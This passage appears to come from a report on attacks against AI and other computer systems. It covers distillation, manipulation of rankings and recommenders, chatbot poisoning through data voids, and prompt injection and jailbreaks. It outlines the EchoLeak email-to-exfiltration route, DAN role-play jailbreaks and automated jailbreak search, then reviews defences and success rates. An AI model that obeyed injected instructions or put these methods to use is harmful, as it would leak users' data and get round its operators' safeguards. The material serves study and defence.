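### Whether distillation is theft

The accused companies have said little. They had not publicly answered the February accusations when *The Economist* covered them, in an article republished as Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and accused the US of double standards because American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

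*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calling the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the seven companies Anthropic accused in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

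Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told *The Economist* that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. The phrase is figurative, because distillers collect a model's answers and use them to train their own model, whereas the attack on ada and babbage recovered actual weights. Critics, as well as *Computer Weekly*, point out that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training on others' work without permission.

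The word "theft" fits some parts of this conduct better than others. Anthropic says that the resellers who supplied the accounts used stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, which would be theft whatever the customers did with the answers. Training on answers that someone has paid for is harder to call theft. It may break the terms of service, but the US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that copyright does not protect material generated entirely by AI. Covert distillation is still an attack in the sense used in this history, because it takes information from a system against its operator's interests.

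Some of the data may come from people who did not intend to copy anything. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells students, programmers and hobbyists in China access to American models, often 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers can afford these discounts partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, doubts that the US government can do much about such a profitable trade.

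The US agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limits at once. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers, or sending their requests to a weaker model, without telling them. These measures could harm honest users, as could the random wrong answers that Lowd and Meek rejected for spam filters. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and not know why.

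In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, and that its classifiers could operate while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These results are early, and distillers adapt. Before one of the campaigns in the September report, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

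## Exploiting a system's known biases

Bias exploitation is the deliberate use of a system's predictable biases against its operator or users. Search engines, for example, tend to favour pages that many other pages link to, and chatbots often repeat what they find online. An attacker who knows these tendencies may not need a copy of the system to make it promote a product or a false story, and the system goes on working as usual.

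A bank's model that rejects too many reliable borrowers from one district is unfair, even if nobody planned it. A fraudster exploits a bias when they notice that the model rarely flags applicants from another district and give a false address there.

### Links and ratings

Google's early ranking method treated a link as a recommendation. It ranked a page higher for a phrase if enough other pages linked to it with that phrase as the link text. In a Google bomb, many people add such links to their own pages. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, searches for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography, and searches for "waffles" led to John Kerry's website.

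Spammers exploited the same bias for money. They built link farms (groups of sites that exist mainly to supply links) and posted links in comments on other people's blogs. By January 2007 Google had changed its ranking method, and a search for "miserable failure" brought up pages about the Google bomb instead. Google estimated that Penguin, a 2012 update aimed at manipulated links, affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Researchers were already calling the subject "adversarial information retrieval" in 2000, four years before the first experiments on evading learned spam filters.

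Ratings are easy to manipulate when few people have contributed to them. Suppose 20 people have given a film an average of 2.5 out of 5, and ten fake accounts then give it a 5. The new average is

(20 × 2.5 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 100 / 30 ≈ 3.33

If 2,000 people had rated the film, the same ten accounts would have raised its average only to 2.51.

A recommender system uses ratings to suggest items that a particular person may like. In 2004, O'Mahony and colleagues showed that fake users could raise or lower its predictions. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, extended this work to the lists of suggestions that people see. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the website MovieLens.

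One of the two methods they attacked, called user-user, finds the 20 most similar people who have rated a film and predicts

predicted rating = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵥ(rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ wᵥ

Here r̄ᵤ is the user's average rating. For each similar person v, rᵥ is that person's rating of the film, r̄ᵥ is their average rating, and wᵥ measures how similar they are to the user. If all 20 similar people were fake accounts with an average of 3.6 that gave the film a 5, a user with an average of 3.5 would get a prediction of 3.5 + 1.4 = 4.9.

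The fake accounts therefore had to resemble real users. In the simpler attack, they gave each film a random rating centred on 3.6, the average for the whole site. In the better one, they centred each rating on that film's own average, which many sites publish. In both attacks, all the accounts gave the top rating to 22 target films. The table shows how 100 fake accounts affected the predictions and each user's top 40 suggestions.

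| Method | Fake ratings centred on | Average rise in predicted rating | Target films in the top 40, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Site average | 0.83 | 0.57 and about 10 |
| User-user | Each film's average | 1.30 | 0.57 and about 11.5 |
| Item-item | Site average | 0.07 | 0.24 and about 0.8 |
| Item-item | Each film's average | 0.47 | 0.24 and about 0.5 |

The item-item method predicts a rating from the user's own ratings of similar films. Fake accounts can change which films count as similar but not how the user rated them, which probably explains why the method was harder to manipulate. The method could also behave unpredictably. When an attack used 100 fake accounts with random ratings to try to lower the target films' rankings, those films instead appeared in the top 40 more than four times as often.

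Lam and Riedl warned that operators might not notice such attacks, because the system's average error rose by at most 0.023 points. But they had not tried to hide the attacks, and the number of ratings would have been conspicuous. The 100 accounts made up only 1.3% of the users, yet each rated every film, so together they supplied about a third as many ratings as all the real users.

Because the system learns from the ratings, this is also a kind of poisoning. Sellers had an obvious motive, and manipulation was already happening. Lam and Riedl mention two episodes of abuse at Amazon, and eBay users who bought good feedback from one another.

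### Unequal error rates

Some classifiers make more mistakes about one group of people than another. The best-known measurement, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

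When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of the women in this group.

Recognising a particular person is a different task, but its error rates also still differ between groups. In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. In December 2025, the UK government published tests of software that police use to search their collection of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the collection produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian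 people and 5.5% for black people.

An impostor could benefit from such a gap. Suppose a passport gate wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 from one group and 1 in 100 from another. A gang has 100 stolen passports and wants one that will work for a particular member. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passport works is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1% for the first group

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for the second

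The gang could use similar software at home to look for a match, then take only the most promising passport to the gate. Nobody would have to alter a photograph or wear a disguise.

An attacker might also try to create or widen a gap in how a model treats two groups. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo adapted Biggio's earlier search for the most harmful training example to look for one that increased this gap instead. They tested the attack on artificial data and on records used to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend.

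Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues measured the gap directly in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2021), partly by comparing the shares of two groups that get a favourable decision. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. In their anchoring attack, the attacker adds mislabelled records very similar to real ones. For example, records that resemble those of reliable female borrowers but are labelled "defaulted" would teach the model to reject such women. Another attack searches for records that strengthen the link between a person's group and the model's decision.

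A rival could use these methods to get a lender into trouble under discrimination law, or a bigot could use them to harm the group itself. However, both teams worked with research datasets and could insert records into the training data, which outsiders can seldom do at a bank or court. There seems to be no publicly documented real attack of this kind. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, since prejudice in old records can produce the same gap without an attacker.

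### Chatbots and gaps in the web

Chatbots learn from web pages in training, and many also search the web before answering. An attacker can exploit both by publishing ordinary-looking false claims, without the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a single page on his own website. He wrote that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology journalists and made up the results of a contest in South Dakota, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated his claim to be a champion. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that his page had little competition because hardly anyone searched for the subject. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void.

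Companies already sell this kind of influence. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes a case in China where chatbots recommended a fake fitness tracker within hours, and some still did a day after the fraud came to light. Tools for manipulating chatbots cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. The sites were so awkward to read that the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected they were meant for machines. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence language models.

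In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that the plan was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that such material could "change worldwide AI".

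NewsGuard tested 15 false claims with three kinds of prompt. According to UNITED24 Media, some were innocent questions, some assumed that the claim was true, and some came from a user who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no answer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The 33% includes answers to prompts that asked for propaganda, so it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

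Academic researchers got a much lower figure in their own test on 22 April 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim.

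Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, because nearly all appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They argued that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

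The low figure is good evidence that these chatbots seldom endorsed well-known falsehoods, though it rests on only 13 different questions. The argument about causes is weaker. A propagandist who floods the web will have most success where nobody else has written anything, so we would expect citations to be confined to obscure subjects under either explanation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. It is also hard to tell from finished answers whether a claim came from the model's training or from a web search.

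Some evidence supports the training route. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's research group DFRLab, found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and signs that models had absorbed some of them. But developers can remove such material before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the network's sites.

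The Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, published by Centrum.cz, links the Pravda network to the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. The comparison is misleading because Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger phrase, while a false story about Ukraine usually has to compete with accurate reporting. The article also describes a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries.

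### Newer tests

The tests of 2026 gave very different results, largely because they used different questions. In July, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

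They also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, even though the comparison favored the search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

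The British think tank Demos tested how AI models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU sanctions that poses as a human rights group. Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that the test covered 3,000 answers from five models. According to lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of the answers used the group's material in ways that could help spread it, such as repeating its claims uncritically, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, two small models that were no longer new. OpenAI replied that it had retired its model and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT.

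The highest figures come from questions chosen to fall into data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Russian-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Only some of these answers stated the claim as fact: 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's, or about 20% and 34% of all the answers each model gave.

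Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of this to stating it as fact.

Nobody knows how often real users ask such questions. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU get at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The group combined survey data on chatbot use, Google search trends and an estimate of how many answers people get per visit, so an error in any of these would affect the total.

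GDI tried blocking 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. Before the block, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. Afterwards, they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar in the two conditions (10 in one and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to show whether blocking helped. Publishing accurate information may work better. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

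## Jailbreaks and prompt injection against language models

A web page can do more to a chatbot than supply false information. If the page contains instructions, the chatbot may carry them out.

### One stream of text

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Markers can show where each piece starts, but they are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to obey the operator than a document, but it cannot guarantee this.

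*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to check whether CVs meet a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter intended the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

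SQL databases had a similar problem. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types commands where the site expects something like a name. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database the command with a gap for the name, and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever is in the gap as a name, even if it looks like code.

A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls the popular comparison between the two dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. The article instead describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks.

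People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few were protected against injection. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their software.

### From a translation trick to hidden instructions

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which a user asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that task and write something else, and the model followed it. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain such tricks, but the model still followed the instruction in the text.

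The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection.

Also in 2022, Perez and Ribeiro distinguished attacks that replace the model's task with another, as Goodside's did, from attacks that make the model reveal its operator's instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers later found a few fixed questions could extract more than 60% of such instructions from some models.

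In most of these early cases, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined what would happen if the instructions came from someone else. This had become urgent because Microsoft had just connected its Bing chatbot to web search, and companies were announcing assistants that would read people's email.

Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in material that a model might retrieve. They tested these instructions on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and the researchers found that text on the page, even text the user couldn't see, could control the chatbot. Some of the systems they studied filtered what users typed but not what the model retrieved.

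According to the paper, an attacker with this control might collect a user's personal details, recommend a fraudulent website, distort a summary or disable the chatbot's search function. An assistant that could both read and send email might forward the malicious instructions to everyone in the user's address book, like a computer worm. The attacker could often just state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps.

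Greshake and colleagues gave examples rather than success rates, so their paper shows that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work. It also explains why attackers might prefer prompt injections to backdoors. An attacker has to influence a model's training to plant a backdoor, whereas anyone who can write a web page or an email can attempt a prompt injection.

### From an email to leaked data

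Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information through Copilot by sending the employee a single email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the route, which in outline was as follows:

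1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer automatically tries to load a picture from that address.
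5. The request carries the confidential details to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft's defences along this route included a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers and a limit on which websites the program could contact. Aim Security got past all of them and reported the problem privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

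INCIBE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft's severity rating for EchoLeak as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection developed into a working method of stealing data from a commercial AI system. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also began with an email and made Copilot search the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link before any data left. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click. As far as anyone knows, neither attack was used outside demonstrations.

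Researchers soon found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and read a user's Gmail. The attack, called ShadowLeak, used hidden text in an email to make the agent find sensitive information and include it in a request to the attacker's website. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI learned of the problem in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

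In both cases, the model's mistake was only part of the problem. Copilot could not send email, but data leaked because ordinary software contacted an address that Copilot had written. A developer can block such requests even if the model follows every instruction in its input.

### Jailbreaks by role-play

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the attack needs no hidden document. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many users reported that they could get round its restrictions, typically by making up a scene in which the chatbot had no rules or asking it to play a character who ignored them. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users shared such prompts in public, so people could copy them without knowing anything about machine learning. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, was harder to jailbreak but that doing so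 was still possible.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two general explanations for why safety training fails. One is that a model has competing objectives. Its developers train it to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, but also train it to refuse harmful requests. These aims conflict when a harmful request comes with an instruction that seems innocent by itself. Role-play creates such a conflict because a model that refuses the request also has to break character.

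The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers less than the model can do. A model learns from text in many languages and formats, but its safety training uses a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore understand a request in an uncommon language well enough to answer it, but not recognise that it should refuse. If this is right, a model that gains new abilities also gains new weaknesses unless its safety training expands to match.

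Vassilev and colleagues use the two explanations to classify jailbreaks written by hand, but the explanations are less helpful for predicting which new jailbreak will succeed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis, and describes the reasons safeguards fail against particular attacks as still poorly understood.

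### Searching for jailbreaks automatically

Researchers then automated the search for jailbreaks. One method adapts the gradient attacks on image classifiers. It searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply, using the model's parameters as a guide. Attackers can run the search on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and some of the resulting text also works on commercial models.

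Another method works without access to the target model's parameters. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attacker model then uses that judgment to improve its next prompt, without human help. In some versions, the attacker model holds a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually approaches the forbidden subject.

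An operator can block a jailbreak that is circulating online, but an automated attacker can keep producing new ones as long as someone pays for the computing power. The same program is equally useful to developers, who can run it on their own models before release and train them on the jailbreaks it finds.

### Training and filters

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to try to redirect a model with malicious instructions, and trains the model to resist them while still doing what the user asked. Other developers have trained models to rank instructions by their source, so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's and instructions in a document have no authority. The operator can also label outside text as data. According to David C, such labels make injection harder but cannot separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does.

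Most companies add filters, which are usually separate models that check the user's request, the main model's answer or both. A filter helps most when it fails on different inputs from the main model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that the two may fail together. David C advises against relying on lists of banned phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Rule-based spam filters had the same weakness. Trained filters can also have trouble with new attacks, as Hashmi's email detector did in the second phase of the contest.

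In tests during 2025, adaptive attackers defeated most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, much as they had defeated earlier defences for image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues had described the same pattern that March, and attributed it partly to designers finding it difficult and slow to try to break their own defences.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows why failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to block answers to dangerous questions about cybersecurity and biology. According to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, the company said that hackers had tested the safeguards extensively and none had got past them. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access ended on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. Poireault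 (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a jailbreak had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques.

Filters can also block legitimate work, since a programmer trying to fix a security flaw may ask the same question as one who wants to exploit it. When Fable's filters block a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers it, which reduces the harm of a mistaken block. The filters in Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those in Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer filters are just as robust. If so, most of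 the requests they no longer block were probably harmless.

### The success rates of 2026

AI companies publish their test results in system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, both record large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The Anthropic figures come from *Section 8*, a set of notes on its card.

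| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: web-browsing agent, share of test environments breached | 80.41% (Opus 4.6) | 0.68% (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic: agent operating a computer, single attempt | 17.8% (Opus 4.6) | 0.43% (Mythos Preview) |
| OpenAI: GPT-Red's attacks through outside content | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gray Swan: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

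The tests used different attacks and counted success differently, so the rows do not show which company's models are safer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for other firms, used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. The attacks covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer, and their aims included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

Repeated attempts explain part of the difference between Astra's two rates. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

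1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

This comes to 8.5% when p is about 0.6%. The attempts aren't actually independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. But the formula shows why a low success rate per attempt can be falsely reassuring when an attacker can keep trying.

An attacker can also send one message to many people. If an email reached a million agents and 0.21% obeyed it, the attacker would hijack about 2,100. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's rate is an average over attacks by a specialised system, and an ordinary criminal's email might succeed much less often. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that tests can miss weaknesses that someone with more time, money or luck would find.

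Mythos Preview's 0.68% is one breach in 148 test environments. With additional safeguards, there were none. Zero breaches in 148 environments is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and the result applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic reported in June that a later model, Mythos 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of injection through outside content.

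Instructions in outside content remain harder for models to resist than direct prompt injection, OpenAI's term for a user's attempts to override the operator. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted this difference for GPT-5.6, and it persists in Astra, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. One likely reason is that an agent sometimes has to follow instructions in a document. For example, a coding agent asked to install a program must carry out the steps in the program's manual while ignoring any malicious ones.

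Jailbreak tests also show progress, but with higher failure rates. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor a newer model. Attacker models wrote the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. It also tested the models against attackers that could hold a conversation and change their approach, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

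The system card reports jailbreak tests run without the filters that protect the public version. The results therefore overstate how often an ordinary user could get a harmful answer, but they help readers judge how much protection would remain if the filters failed.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since no current defence stops every injection, developers can also limit what an agent can do after it follows one. David C recommends assuming that an attacker who can put text in front of an agent can use all of its tools, and asking what the worst result would be. The most useful safeguards are then ordinary software rules that don't depend on a language model, such as a rule that an agent can never send data to an unfamiliar address.

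David C takes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista the principle that a model should have no more permissions than the person whose text it is reading. A company would not let a stranger search its internal files, so an agent should lose access to those files while it reads a stranger's email. This rule would have prevented EchoLeak in Copilot, because the model could not have read the attacker's email and the confidential documents together.

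It would also have made Copilot less useful. An employee may want help answering a customer's email with information from internal records, which requires access to both. Microsoft reportedly lets organisations keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that the assistant may then miss relevant information.

Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the outside text but has no tools, and it passes only limited results, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list, to a second model that has tools but never sees the text. This works well for a task like booking a meeting, but it is harder to apply when the agent has to decide what to do next from what a document says, as in the installation manual example.

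Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. Attackers often need several attempts to make an injection work, and the failures may leave traces, such as an agent trying to use a tool it has no permission for. Operators who log these failures may be able to react before an attempt succeeds. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems in which even a rare successful attack would be intolerable.

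## Using generative AI to attack people and computers

When someone misuses an AI system, it does what its user asks, and the victim is a third party who may never have used it. Some criminals have to jailbreak a model first. Others make requests that look innocent, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) therefore considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and advises governments to concentrate on the resulting harm.

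Forgery, fraud, propaganda and computer break-ins are older than generative AI. A model can make them cheaper, faster or more convincing, or supply a skill the criminal lacks. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because most of the evidence consists of individual cases and reports by the companies whose models the criminals used.

### Face swaps and sexual images

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which a neural network had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Film studios could already do something similar at great expense. The new software ran on a home computer, although it needed many pictures of the victim and hours of processing.

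Most victims of early deepfakes were women placed in pornography, though much of the public worry at the time was about forged speeches by politicians. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by the company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Deeptrace could count only videos it found on the web, so the count leaves out forgeries used privately for fraud or blackmail.

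By early 2026, people could make such an image by typing one sentence. Users of X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

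The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The group also did not see users' prompts, so it could not tell how many images showed real people without their consent. Its figures are better evidence of how fast the tool worked than of the number of victims. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Many users had not needed a jailbreak, so the company could prevent much of the harm by changing what its product allowed.

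### Voices on the telephone

Thieves can use a copied voice to pose as someone the victim trusts. In 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer blamed AI software, but no recording became public, and a human mimic could have made the call. In a larger case, reported in early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video conference. The police said all the other participants were forgeries.

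*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) measured how realistic cloned voices are. Listeners judged a cloned voice and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas an employee may know the boss's voice well. But the listeners knew that some voices were fake, and a victim usually has no such warning.

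Copying a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The US communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

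Political campaigns have since used forgeries openly. In October 2025, the committee that supports Republican candidates for the US Senate released an advertisement aimed at the 2026 midterm elections. It showed an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeating that "every day gets better for us" during a government shutdown. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Schumer had said this to a news site, but not on camera, so the committee chose the tone and facial expression, which can change what viewers think a speaker meant.

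Rescorla doubts that software can reliably detect such material and thinks it may be more useful to help publishers prove where genuine recordings came from. This would help a newspaper check a politician's speech, but it would do little for the victim of a sexual image, which can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake.

### Personal emails at low cost

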